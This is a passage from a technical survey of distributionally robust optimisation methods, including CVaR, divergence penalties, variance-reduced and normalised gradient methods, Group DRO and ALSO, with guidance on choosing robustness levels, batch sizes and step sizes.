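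An approximate answer may be enough, and a penalised method can give one if $\nu$ is chosen in proportion to the target accuracy, because the penalty lowers CVaR by at most $\frac{\nu}{2}(\frac1\alpha - 1)$. Ge and Jiang reject this because the bounds for earlier methods become $1/\varepsilon$ or, for Prospect, $1/\varepsilon^3$, with step sizes that shrink with $\varepsilon$. DRAGO's bound is better. By strong convexity, the squared distance between the two minimisers is at most $\frac{\nu}{\mu}(\frac1\alpha-1)$, so $\nu$ must be of order $\mu\varepsilon$ for a fixed $\alpha$. Then $\sqrt\delta$ is of order $G/(\mu\sqrt\varepsilon)$, the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as for SOREL. By these bounds, DRAGO with a tiny penalty is about as good as SOREL without one.

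### Does a full-gradient method beat DRAGO's bound?

Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, analyse optimistic mirror-prox as a step towards ALSO, their optimiser for neural networks. The method computes every loss and gradient at each step instead of sampling. It extrapolates both by adding to the latest value a fraction of its change since the previous step, which damps cycling between the model parameters and the loss weights. It multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, so the weights stay positive without a projection.

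For convex losses and a KL penalty over all possible weights, Feoktistov and colleagues prove linear convergence with a total number of loss and gradient evaluations proportional to $n$. They contrast this with $n\sqrt n$ for DRAGO, but DRAGO's table counts elementary operations, including the $d$ operations for each gradient. DRAGO's extra $\sqrt n$ remains when both are counted in evaluations.

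The difference comes from how each proof measures changes in the weights. DRAGO's proof uses Euclidean distance, in which the KL penalty can be $n$ times less curved than the χ² penalty, so $\delta$ becomes $n\delta$ in its bound. Feoktistov and colleagues avoid this extra factor of $n$ by measuring the weights by KL divergence. Their theorem uses one coefficient for both penalties, but rescaling $w$ extends it to separate values and gives about $n(\kappa + \sqrt\delta)$ evaluations. With no cap on the weights, $\kappa_{\mathcal Q} = n$, and DRAGO's bound is about $n(\kappa + \sqrt{n\delta})$. For $n = 1{,}000$, $\kappa = 100$ and $\delta = 1$, DRAGO's bound is roughly 132,000 evaluations, compared with 101,000 for Feoktistov and colleagues.

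So the claim holds for the KL penalty on the full set of weights, by a modest margin in this example. It does not hold for CVaR with a χ² penalty, where DRAGO's bound has no extra $\sqrt n$ and was only 2,200 at the same values. One clear practical advantage of the full-gradient method is that it needs no table of past gradients.

### Losses that are not convex

All these guarantees assume convex losses. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, drop that assumption for a broad class of two-player problems. Their method computes a full gradient at intervals and, in between, updates it by adding the change in a small batch's gradient from one iterate to the next. It also pulls $w$ towards a slowly moving average of its past values.

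For smooth problems over $n$ examples, the number of samples needed is of order $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$ if the objective is strongly concave in $q$, as it is when the penalty coefficient $\nu$ is positive, and $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^4$ if it is only concave, as when $\nu = 0$. Because $\varepsilon$ bounds the size of the gradients in $w$ and $q$, after allowing for the constraints, the result guarantees a nearly stationary point, which may be far from the best parameters. The hidden constants can also grow with $n$ in the robust problem, because one example contributes $nq_i\ell_i(w)$ to the average and the gradient of this term in $q$ has length $n\ell_i(w)$.

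## Robust training of neural networks

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so some of the guarantees above no longer hold. At any fixed $w$, the gradient formula still holds if the losses are differentiable and the worst-case weights are unique. CVaR still bounds the average loss of every large enough subgroup, and the bounds on the gap between $F$ and the mini-batch surrogate $F_m$ also hold without convexity.

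With the non-convex losses of neural networks, only the guarantees about reaching the minimum fail. When losses are convex, a small enough step against the gradient brings $w$ closer to the minimiser, but a non-convex objective can have many local minima, and following the gradient downhill may lead to a poor one. The linear convergence rates of Prospect and DRAGO also need strong convexity, which a ridge penalty provides only if $\mu$ exceeds the strongest downward curvature of the losses.

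Primal-dual methods may have no saddle point to find. Suppose two examples have losses $2 + w - w^2$ and $2 - w - w^2$, where $w$ lies between −1 and 1. One player chooses $w$ to minimise the weighted loss, and the other chooses the weights on the examples to maximise it. If the first player chooses first, the lowest worst-case loss is 2. If the second player chooses first, the best choice is equal weights, and the first player then gets a loss of 1 at $w = 1$ or $w = -1$. These two values would be equal at a saddle point, so this example has none.

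### What a near-stationary point guarantees

Finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is NP-hard in general, so most theorems guarantee only a near-stationary point, a $w$ with $\|\nabla F(w)\| \le \varepsilon$. This bounds the slope of the objective at $w$ but not how far $F(w)$ is above the minimum.

A stationary point can be a bad local minimum, a saddle point or even a maximum. Suppose a model predicts $\max(0, wx)$, and every training example has input 1 and target 1. Any negative $w$ gives a prediction of 0, a squared loss of 1/2 and a gradient of zero, although $w = 1$ fits the data perfectly. Reweighting doesn't help because all the examples have the same loss.

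Objectives with kinks need a different definition. The slope of $|w|$ is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the minimum, so no nearby point counts as near-stationary. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) uses the gradient of a smoothed objective, the Moreau envelope

$$\min_{w'} \big\{ F(w') + c\,\|w' - w\|^2 \big\},$$

where $c$ is large enough to make $F(w) + \frac c2\|w\|^2$ convex. If this gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$, then $w$ lies within $\varepsilon/(2c)$ of a point where $F$ has a subgradient no longer than $\varepsilon$.

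Guarantees on the loss itself require much more structure. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove one in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* for a single neuron with a known activation function, trained on several groups with arbitrary label noise. If the inputs in each group are sufficiently well spread, their algorithm finds parameters $\hat w$ whose squared distance from the best robust parameters $w^\star$ is at most $C \cdot \mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon$, where $C$ is a constant and OPT is the loss of $w^\star$ on its worst group. They point out that near-stationarity does not guarantee learning even for a single neuron without distribution shift.

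### Normalised gradients for divergence penalties

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved the first convergence rate for general smooth non-convex losses under a broad class of f-divergence penalties. Like the dual methods for convex losses, theirs learns the threshold $\eta$ along with the model by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(w, \eta) = \eta + \frac{\nu}{n}\sum_i f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_i(w) - \eta}{\nu}\Big).$$

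Let $t_i = (f^*)'\big((\ell_i - \eta)/\nu\big)$ be the multiplier on example $i$. The two derivatives are

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = \frac1n\sum_i t_i \nabla\ell_i(w), \qquad \partial_\eta \mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac1n\sum_i t_i .$$

At the best threshold, the multipliers average 1. Moving $\eta$ there shifts all of them in the same direction and changes their average by $|\partial_\eta\mathcal{L}|$. If each loss is $G$-Lipschitz, this changes the gradient in $w$ by at most $G|\partial_\eta\mathcal{L}|$, and therefore

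$$\|\nabla F(w)\| \le \|\nabla_w\mathcal{L}\| + G\,|\partial_\eta\mathcal{L}| .$$

Making both derivatives small is enough to find a near-stationary point of the robust objective.

A poor threshold can make $\mathcal{L}$ very steep. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a noisy quadratic loss, but it also happens without noise. If every loss is $w^2$, the robust objective is also $w^2$, with second derivative 2 everywhere. Under the χ² penalty with $\nu = 1$ and the threshold $\eta$ fixed at 0, $\mathcal{L} = \frac12\big((1+w^2)^2 - 1\big)$. At $w = 1$ the gradient in $w$ is 4 and the second derivative is 8, while at $w = 10$ they are 2,020 and 602. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves 0.04 from $w = 1$, but from $w = 10$ it jumps to −10.2 and then diverges.

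The curvature is high here because the multipliers average far more than 1, but this also makes $\partial_\eta\mathcal{L}$ large. The curvature therefore grows at most linearly with the size of the gradient. Similarly, the variance of the stochastic gradient is at most a constant plus a multiple of the squared gradient. The proofs assume that the losses have bounded variance across examples, but the losses can be arbitrarily large.

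Normalised SGD with momentum uses these two facts. Let $z = (w, \eta/G)$, and let $g$ be the gradient of a random batch with respect to $z$. Each step is

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta) g, \qquad z \leftarrow z - s\,\frac{v}{\|v\|} .$$

Every step has length $s$, however large the gradient is. If the true gradient has length $D$ and the curvature is at most $K_0 + K_1 D$, an accurate step lowers the objective by at least $sD - \frac12(K_0 + K_1D)s^2$. When $s \le 1/K_1$, the $K_1 D$ term in the curvature cancels at most half of $sD$.

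Normalisation on its own can move the parameters in the wrong direction. For example, if the gradient is 9 for a tenth of the draws and −0.5 for the rest, it averages 0.45, but normalising leaves only its sign, which averages −0.8. Momentum reduces this problem by averaging recent gradients before the method normalises them. The theorem also requires a large enough batch.

For the χ² penalty, the number of gradient evaluations is at most of order

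$$G^2\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu^2}\Big)\Big(L + \frac{G^2}{\nu}\Big)\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the losses and $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting value and the minimum. The power of $\varepsilon$ is the same as for plain SGD on an ordinary smooth non-convex objective. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many evaluations, and halving an already small $\nu$ takes about eight times as many. The guarantee applies to the gradient averaged over all iterates, so the last iterate may be worse.

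CVaR needs smoothing first because its conjugate has a kink. Jin and colleagues replace the conjugate with $\frac1\alpha\log(1 - \alpha + \alpha e^y)$, which keeps every multiplier below $1/\alpha$. The resulting objective is the same as the Safe KL of Gladin and colleagues with $\tau = \alpha$, apart from a constant and a shift in the threshold. Plain SGD then achieves the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate without normalisation.

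They tested both methods by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 160,000 face photographs labelled by age and on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. With the χ² penalty, normalised SGD with momentum converged on the age task after 25 epochs, while plain SGD had not converged after 100. Training on smoothed CVaR also led to a lower final CVaR than training on CVaR directly, which gave a curve with many spikes.

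ResNet-18 uses ReLU activations, whose kinks violate the smoothness assumption. Gürbüzbalaban, Ruszczyński and Zhu (2020), in *A Stochastic Subgradient Method for Distributionally Robust Non-Convex Learning*, allow such kinks. They minimise the mean loss plus a multiple $\kappa$ of the average excess above the mean. For example, losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have a mean of 4 and an average excess of $6/5 = 1.2$, so the objective is 5.2 when $\kappa = 1$. Their method converges to stationary points with probability one, but they give no convergence rate.

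### KL penalties as a ratio of averages

The KL penalty falls outside the theorem for normalised SGD because the curvature of its conjugate has no upper limit. Qi, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat it as a compositional problem, one that applies a non-linear function to an average. The gradient is

$$\nabla F(w) = \frac{\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\nu}\,\nabla\ell_i}{\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\nu}} .$$

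A mini-batch estimate is biased because it divides by a noisy average. Their method, COVER, keeps running estimates of the numerator and the denominator instead. After a step from $w_{\text{old}}$ to $w_{\text{new}}$, it draws an example $i$ and updates the denominator estimate $u$ by

$$u \leftarrow e^{\ell_i(w_{\text{new}})/\nu} + (1-a)\big(u - e^{\ell_i(w_{\text{old}})/\nu}\big).$$

At $a = 1$, the new example replaces the old estimate. With a small $a$, COVER keeps most of the old estimate and adds the change in one example's exponential between the two iterates. This change is small when $w$ moves little, so it adds little noise. The numerator estimate $v$ follows the same rule, and each step changes $w$ by $-s\,v/u$.

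COVER evaluates two gradients per example but needs no large batches and no table of $n$ weights. It takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ gradient evaluations in total, up to logarithmic factors. Qi and colleagues write this as $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ because their $\varepsilon$ bounds the squared gradient. The $\varepsilon^{-3}$ bound assumes losses between 0 and $B$, and its constants can be very large. To control the logarithm, the proof subtracts $B$ from every loss, so the denominator can be as small as $e^{-B/\nu}$. At $B = 10$ and $\nu = 1$, dividing by it can multiply errors by about 22,000.

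A restarted version, RECOVER, has a guarantee on the objective itself under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, $\|\nabla F(w)\|^2 \ge 2c\,(F(w) - \min F)$ for some $c > 0$. Under this condition every stationary point is a global minimum, and RECOVER brings the objective within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum using on the order of $1/(c\varepsilon)$ samples. The model in the earlier example violates the condition because its gradient is zero at every negative $w$.

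### Hard constraints and privacy

With a radius constraint, small values of $\nu$ are again a problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep $\nu$ above a small value $\nu_0$, which changes the objective by at most $2\nu_0\rho$. For bounded losses and a χ² constraint, they bound the number of operations at order $\varepsilon^{-11}$. They also cover a family of divergences between χ² and KL, for which the exponent grows in magnitude without limit as the divergence approaches KL.

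*Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) treats the KL constraint itself and presents its complexity as nearly optimal, but Zhang and colleagues describe the required computation as exponential. Both descriptions can be right if the complexity is nearly optimal only in its dependence on $\varepsilon$, since the constants can grow exponentially in $B/\nu$.

More recent work adds differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the trained model. Changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon_p}$ times its original value, plus a small constant $\delta$. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, add Gaussian noise to variance-reduced gradients. As in Khan and Xu's method, most steps update the gradient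 estimate by adding only the gradient's change since the previous iterate. These changes are small when the parameters move little, so hiding one record's effect on them takes less noise.

For bounded losses and $d$ parameters, the expected gradient norm is at most of order $(\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon_p))^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the best known bound for private ERM with non-convex losses. Eight times as much data lowers the bound by a factor of four.

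Xu and colleagues tested their two methods on CIFAR-10 with five of the ten classes cut to 100 images each. At $\varepsilon_p = 0.5$, the methods were 56.3% and 53.8% accurate, compared with 41.8% and 43.1% for two earlier private methods. At $\varepsilon_p = 0.1$, attacks that tried to identify training images had areas under the ROC curve of 0.97 and 0.82. With a very small $\delta$, the privacy guarantee should keep this area below about 0.53 when training and comparison images come from the same distribution. A different mix of classes in the two groups could explain some of the excess, but the implementation may also fail to provide the stated privacy.

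### Why stored gradients rarely suit deep learning

Methods such as Prospect assume that each example has one fixed loss function, so that a stored gradient is still useful when the example is next sampled. *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (Defazio and Bottou, 2018) explains how ordinary training practices violate this assumption. Data augmentation crops or flips an image differently each time. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using the mean and variance of the current batch, so an example's loss depends on which other examples are in the batch. Dropout switches off randomly selected units.

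They fixed what they could by reusing the same random transformation within an epoch and resetting the normalisation statistics. They then compared the variance of the gradient estimates from SVRG and SGD on CIFAR-10. SVRG needs to cut the variance to less than a third to make up for its extra computation. On LeNet, a small older network, it cut the variance by a factor of two to four early in training. On two larger networks, ResNet-110 and DenseNet, training used the initial step size until epoch 150, and up to that point SVRG increased the variance for most of each epoch. Even 2% of the way through an epoch, it only halved the variance. DenseNet's parameters moved away from the checkpoint much faster than LeNet's, so the stored gradients soon became useless.

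Memory is another obstacle. At four bytes per entry, a gradient table for 20,000 examples and 2,048 weights takes about 164 MB, but one for a million examples and a billion weights takes 4 petabytes.

Some forms of variance reduction do work in deep learning. In *Variance Reduction in Deep Learning*, Tondji, Kashubin and Cisse (2021) use the cluster structure of a dataset to maintain several momentum terms instead of a gradient for each example, and report faster convergence on CIFAR and ImageNet. Feoktistov and colleagues point to MARS, whose correction resembles COVER's. MARS is an optimiser for language models, which are often trained without augmentation, batch normalisation or dropout.

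A linear model on frozen features avoids these problems if the features stay the same throughout training. The pretrained network has to run with dropout off and constant normalisation statistics, and any augmented copies must come from a fixed list. A program can then compute each feature vector once, and with logarithmic or squared loss every $\ell_i$ is a fixed convex function of the linear weights. The gradient table also stays small because it stores one number per example and class. The ImageNet tests by Levy and colleagues used a linear model of this kind. Fine-tuning the network or drawing new augmentations at every visit brings the problems back.

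### Group DRO

Group DRO reduces the number of weights by assigning one to each predefined group. Its objective is the largest weighted average of the groups' mean losses. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues proposed the standard algorithm for neural networks in 2019. It starts with equal group weights and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a group $g$ uniformly and a random example $i$ from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{s_q \ell_i(w)}$ and rescale all the group weights so that they add up to one.
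3. Move the parameters by $-s_w\,q_g\,\nabla\ell_i(w)$.

For example, suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and $s_q = 0.1$. After 50 draws from each group, the harder group's weight is $e^{0.1 \times 0.8 \times 50} \approx 55$ times the other's, or about 98% of the total. The harder group's loss can then fall before the weights shift back. If the network fits all the training data, every loss is close to zero and the weights barely move.

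The group weights depend mainly on past losses, so a single example gives a nearly unbiased gradient for the current weights. By contrast, mini-batch CVaR has to estimate the whole tail from a few examples. The memory needed for the weights depends only on the number of groups, and augmentation and batch normalisation cause no particular difficulty. However, the method needs group labels, and its convergence guarantee covers only convex losses.

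### ALSO: Adam with gradual weights

Most neural networks train better with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Feoktistov and colleagues combine Adam with exponential weight updates in ALSO (Adaptive Loss Scaling Optimizer). Each weight can belong to a group or a single example. An iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch from the whole dataset, and estimate the weighted gradient and the group losses.
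2. Extrapolate both, as in optimistic mirror-prox. In the experiments, the result is twice the new value minus the old one.
3. Give the extrapolated gradient to Adam to update $w$.
4. Update the group weights using the extrapolated losses $\tilde\ell_g$, a step size $s$ and reference weights $r_g$:

$$q_g \;\propto\; q_g^{\,1 - s\nu}\; r_g^{\,s\nu}\; e^{s\tilde\ell_g} .$$

The factor $r_g^{s\nu}$ comes from the KL penalty and pulls the weights back towards the reference. If the losses stopped changing, the weights would settle at values proportional to $r_g e^{\ell_g/\nu}$, the worst-case weights under that penalty. Feoktistov and colleagues prefer these gradual updates over computing the exact worst case at every step because high losses early in training may only mean that the network has not learned much yet.

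ALSO provably finds a near-stationary point in $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ steps with batches of size $O(\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2)$, for a total of $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ gradient evaluations. The proof assumes that the losses are Lipschitz and smooth, but not necessarily convex, that $\nu$ is positive, and that the gradient and loss estimates are unbiased with variance at most $\sigma^2$ divided by the batch size.

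This result has little bearing on training with one weight per example. ALSO multiplies each sampled loss by the number of weights, so the paper's bound allows $\sigma^2$ to be of order $n^2$, and the required batch would then be larger than the dataset. With a few groups of similar size, $\sigma^2$ is only of the order of the number of groups squared.

The ablations test which parts of ALSO matter. The table gives average scores over 15 runs on four of the 14 tabular datasets, where ALSO used one weight per example. The scores for Weather and California Housing are root-mean-square errors (lower is better), and those for the other two are areas under the ROC curve (higher is better).

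| Optimiser | Weather | California Housing | Ecom Offers | Churn Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, tuned separately | 1.521 | 0.460 | 0.581 | 0.862 |
| Adam with ALSO's settings | 1.520 | 0.455 | 0.597 | 0.862 |
| ALSO without extrapolation | 1.521 | 0.453 | 0.598 | 0.860 |
| ALSO | 1.493 | 0.450 | 0.598 | 0.867 |
| ALSO with Adam for the weights too | 1.497 | 0.446 | 0.592 | 0.865 |

Feoktistov and colleagues conclude that removing extrapolation significantly worsens performance. It clearly does on Weather, but on most of the 14 datasets the difference is small. The ablations also do not isolate the benefit of reweighting. On Ecom Offers, Adam with ALSO's settings does almost as well as ALSO. On Weather, the whole gain disappears without extrapolation, but extrapolation also changes the gradient that Adam receives. A run with extrapolated gradients and uniform weights would separate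 the two effects, but the ablations do not include one.

Using Adam for the weights as well improved the average score on six of the 14 datasets. It did worse on image classification when one class had at least ten times as many examples as the other. In a timing test with ResNet-18, batches of 64 and up to a million weights, the weight update took less time than Adam's update of the model, and computing the gradients took far longer than either.

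## Choosing the robustness level, batch size and step sizes

The uncertainty set, the shift cost $\nu$ or radius $\rho$, and the ridge penalty $\mu$ define the problem, so changing any of them changes which parameters are best. Step sizes and epoch lengths affect only how fast and how closely an optimiser approaches those parameters. The batch size of mini-batch SGD affects both the optimiser's progress and the parameters it approaches, because small batches replace the objective with a milder surrogate. Mehta and colleagues describe Prospect as having a single hyperparameter, by which they mean its step size, but users still have to choose a spectrum, $\nu$ and $\mu$.

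Step sizes can be compared by their training objective, but robustness levels cannot. A robust objective is never below the average loss of the same model, so choosing the $\alpha$ with the lowest training objective would always select ERM. Mehta and colleagues therefore select the step size by training loss and recommend choosing $\mu$ and $\nu$ by validation error.

### Optimiser settings by method

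| Method | Settings | Main risk of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch SGD | step size, batch size | small batches bring the solution closer to ERM |
| SGD on the dual formula | step sizes for $w$ and $\eta$, batch size, starting threshold | a low starting threshold gives very large gradients |
| Safe KL | the same, plus the cap parameter $\tau$ | a large $\tau$ changes the objective, a small one slows convergence |
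| Multilevel Monte Carlo | step size, smallest and largest batch | a small first batch adds noise |
| LSVRG | step size, epoch length | long epochs use outdated weights |
| Prospect | step size | a large step can diverge |
| Saddle-SAGA | step sizes for $w$ and $q$ | equal steps ignore the different scales of $w$ and $q$ |
| DRAGO | one step parameter, block size | large blocks need more gradient evaluations |
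| Normalised SGD | step size, momentum, batch size | a noisy batch can reverse the direction of a step |
| Group DRO | step sizes for $w$ and $q$ | group weights overshoot |
| ALSO | Adam's settings, step size for $q$ | weights react to high losses early in training |

In the Prospect experiments, Mehta and colleagues tuned only the step size for each method. They fixed the batch size of SGD, the epoch length of LSVRG and the ratio of Saddle-SAGA's two step sizes. For each method, they tried ten step sizes between 0.0001 and 3, discarded those that diverged for any random seed, and kept the one with the lowest average training loss over the last ten passes. The income data needed step sizes 100 times smaller because its features are sparse.

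Prospect therefore has the practical advantage of having no second setting whose default can fail. LSVRG's default failed on larger datasets, although on the five regression datasets Saddle-SAGA's default ratio worked about as well as a separate search. Avoiding a search over a second setting can also save many training runs. Searching three values each of $\alpha$, $\nu$ and $\mu$ with ten step sizes takes 270 runs, and a full search that added ten values of another step size would take 2,700.

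### Shrinking and fixed radii

A radius that shrinks as the training set grows corrects for sampling error. With a χ² radius of $\rho = c/n$, and as long as the variance formula holds, the robust objective is

$$\bar\ell + \sqrt{\frac{2c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{n}} .$$

The second term is a fixed number of standard errors of the mean loss. At $c = 1.35$ it is 1.64 standard errors, the usual one-sided 95% confidence limit. Training then selects for models whose low average loss is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, so the method is a form of variance penalty. The term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the problem eventually becomes ordinary minimisation of the expected loss.

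Such a radius gives almost no protection against a shift. With 100 examples and $c = 1.35$, the set includes a group's distribution only if the group makes up at least 97% of the data. With 10,000 examples, the group must make up at least 99.97%.

Protection against shift requires a radius based on the expected change in the data. In the health-risk example, a minority group grows from 10% of the training data to 30% of the patients. The χ² divergence between the mixtures is

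$$\frac12\Big(\frac{0.3^2}{0.1} + \frac{0.7^2}{0.9} - 1\Big) \approx 0.22,$$

and it stays the same however many training examples there are. More data makes the estimate of each group's loss more precise without bringing the two populations closer together.

### A bound with a best radius

Most existing theory lets the radius vanish or studies the worst case over the whole set. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead bound the loss on one particular test distribution. They use Wasserstein sets, which allow data points to move. Let $r$ be the radius, $D$ the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions, and $\Lambda$ the most that the loss can change per unit of movement. With high probability, the robust model's loss on the test distribution exceeds the best achievable loss there by at most

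$$\Lambda\,(D - r)_+ \;+\; C(r) \;+\; \text{terms that do not depend on } r .$$

The first term measures the part of the shift that lies outside the set, and it falls as the radius grows. The regularisation term, $C(r)$, rises with the radius. It is the gap between the worst-case and average loss at the parameters that are best for the training distribution. The remaining terms are a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the difference between the lowest achievable losses on the two distributions. For ERM, the part that depends on the shift is $\Lambda D$.

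Since $C(r)$ can rise by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of radius, no radius gives a smaller bound than $r = D$. For example, if $\Lambda = 1$, $D = 0.5$ and $C(r) = 0.4r$, the first two terms of the bound add up to 0.5 at $r = 0$, 0.2 at $r = 0.5$ and 0.4 at $r = 1$. If instead $C(r) = r$, they add up to 0.5 at every radius up to $D$, so the bound shows no benefit from robustness. This happens in the paper's one-parameter illustration, where DRO and ERM choose the same solution at every radius below 1.

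The size of a shift is rarely known, so Li and colleagues also simulated the effect of choosing the wrong radius. In their simulation, a seller stocked two products, and running out of the second cost more. Average demand rose by 16 units in a known direction, and they varied the radius from a third of the true shift to four times its size. Even a radius far too small improved on ERM when demand rose mainly for the second product. When demand rose mainly for the first, a small radius made little difference and larger ones did increasing harm, because the robust solution kept stocking more of the wrong product. The right radius depends on both the size of the shift and whether it resembles the worst case.

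Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a tolerable loss on the training data, and minimises the rate at which the loss can exceed that level as the distribution moves away from the training distribution. In the same stock problem, it did worse than ERM overall when only the size of the shift was known. It could beat DRO when the direction was known and the size was badly underestimated. A tolerable loss may be easier to specify than a distance between distributions, but choosing it still involves a guess about the shift.

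These bounds do not supply a value for $\alpha$ or $\nu$, because they apply only to Wasserstein sets.

### Why the smallest group share can be too cautious

Setting $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest group makes CVaR an upper bound on every group's average loss. In the health-risk example this means $\alpha = 0.1$, which covers the case where every future patient belongs to the minority. The expected change is much smaller. A rise from 10% to 30% triples the weight of minority examples, so $\alpha = 1/3$ already includes the new mixture. In general, if group $k$ changes from a share $\pi_k$ to $\pi'_k$, the largest sufficient value is

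$$\alpha = \min_k \frac{\pi_k}{\pi'_k}.$$

With error rates of 5% for the majority and 40% for the minority, the model errs on 15.5% of patients in the new mixture. The CVaR of its errors is 25.5% at $\alpha = 1/3$ and 85% at $\alpha = 0.1$. The 85% is more than twice the minority's own error rate because CVaR includes errors from both groups and leaves out most of the patients whom the model classifies correctly. Training at $\alpha = 0.1$ therefore concentrates on a set of hard cases that no real group resembles, and its bound on gradient variance is 3.3 times as high as at $\alpha = 1/3$. Setting $\alpha$ to the smallest share is still reasonable if the aim is to protect each group individually, whatever the future mixture.

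Choosing $\nu$, unlike choosing $\alpha$ or $\rho$, requires knowing the rough scale of the losses. A value that has a strong effect at the start of training may have little effect by the end if the losses become less spread out. For example, suppose $\nu$ is twice the standard deviation of the losses under the χ² penalty, and no weight reaches zero. An example two standard deviations above the mean then gets twice the uniform weight. If training shrinks all the deviations tenfold, the same example gets only 1.1 times the uniform weight, and the equivalent radius falls from 1/8 to 1/800.

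### Batch sizes for a given bias

Levy and colleagues bound the bias of mini-batch CVaR by a term of order $B/\sqrt{\alpha m}$ for losses between 0 and $B$. If the constant is one, the bound falls to 5% of $B$ at $\alpha m = 400$, which means an average of 400 tail examples per batch. The table compares the resulting batch sizes with those required for two specific loss distributions.

| Batch size for a bias of 5% of $B$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ |
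|---|---|---|
| General bound, constant of one | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Loss $B$ on a share $\alpha$ of examples, 0 on the rest | about 570 | about 6,300 |
| Losses spread evenly between 0 and $B$ | 9 | 18 |

A batch this small gives all its weight to its highest loss. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and $B$, the highest of $m$ losses averages $Bm/(m+1)$, and the true CVaR is $B(1 - \alpha/2)$. A batch of 18 is therefore within 5% of the true CVaR on average, even at $\alpha = 0.01$.

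Batches in practice are usually far smaller than the general bound requires. The batch of 64 in the Prospect experiments would contain about six tail examples at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the bound would allow a bias of 40% of $B$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, most such batches would contain one tail example or none, and the bound would give no guarantee. Yet Levy and colleagues found the effect of the bias negligible in most of their tests with batches of 10 to 50. The bound is more useful for deciding how to scale the batch size with $\alpha$ than for choosing the size itself. Cutting $\alpha$ tenfold calls for batches ten times as large to keep the same number of tail examples. One way to check for bias is to train again with twice the batch size and recompute the robust objective on the full training set. If the solution does not improve, bias is probably not the main source of error.

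A small $\nu$ under the KL penalty can also require much larger batches. The Safe KL method of Gladin and colleagues avoids this by lowering the cap parameter $\tau$ instead, but the step size in their theorem is proportional to $\tau$, so lowering $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the steps 100 times smaller.

### Step sizes at small α and ν

A smaller $\nu$ lets the worst-case weights change faster, so the step size has to be smaller. For the χ²-penalised objective, the curvature is at most $L + G^2/\nu$, so gradient descent is safe with a step size of $1/(L + G^2/\nu)$. With $L = G = 1$, the safe step size is 0.5 at $\nu = 1$ and about 0.01 at $\nu = 0.01$.

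The theory for Saddle-SAGA implies a similar dependence. Converted to the notation here, its step for $w$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{6\,(L\kappa_\sigma + 2G^2/\nu)} .$$

For CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ with $L = G = 1$, this is 0.056 at $\nu = 2$ and 0.0008 at $\nu = 0.01$. Prospect's theoretical step size does not depend on $\nu$ once $\nu$ is large enough for the fast rate, but is inversely proportional to $\kappa_\sigma = 1/\alpha$. With $L = 1$ and a small ridge penalty, it is about 0.04 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.008 at $\alpha = 0.1$. These values are a cautious starting point for a search.

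Mehta and colleagues tested how sensitive their comparison was to the problem settings. When they made the spectra steeper, for example by lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25, Prospect remained the best method or close to it. LSVRG became noticeably noisier, which fits its reliance on frozen weights. Cutting the shift cost by a factor of 1,000, or the ridge penalty by a factor of up to 100, did not change the ranking much. They point out that squared loss may already be strongly convex without a ridge penalty, so the regression tests show little about problems that depend on one.

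At $\nu = 0$, LSVRG, Saddle-SAGA and Prospect still appeared to converge linearly in these tests. In their SOREL experiments on the same five regression datasets, Ge and Jiang found that LSVRG and Prospect often stopped short of the optimum. The two groups tuned the methods separately, which may explain part of the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, a small positive $\nu$ is safer for Prospect because its guarantee then applies.

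### Starting points for extreme tails

When SGD learns the CVaR threshold along with the model, each upward move of the threshold is $1/\alpha - 1$ times as large as a downward one. That ratio is 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$ but 99,999 at $\alpha = 10^{-5}$. A threshold that starts too low can jump far above the tail and take a very long time to come back down. A step size small enough to prevent the jump makes progress slow from the start.

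Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, propose a safe start, meaning an initial point where the tail risk is about the same as at the solution or lower. Any sufficiently high initial CVaR threshold qualifies. For a class of convex problems, they prove that a safe start, together with gradient estimates whose relative noise stays low, keeps the number of samples from growing exponentially as the tail event becomes rarer. They also construct problems where the number does grow exponentially if either condition fails, and an unsafe start can cause this even with exact gradients.

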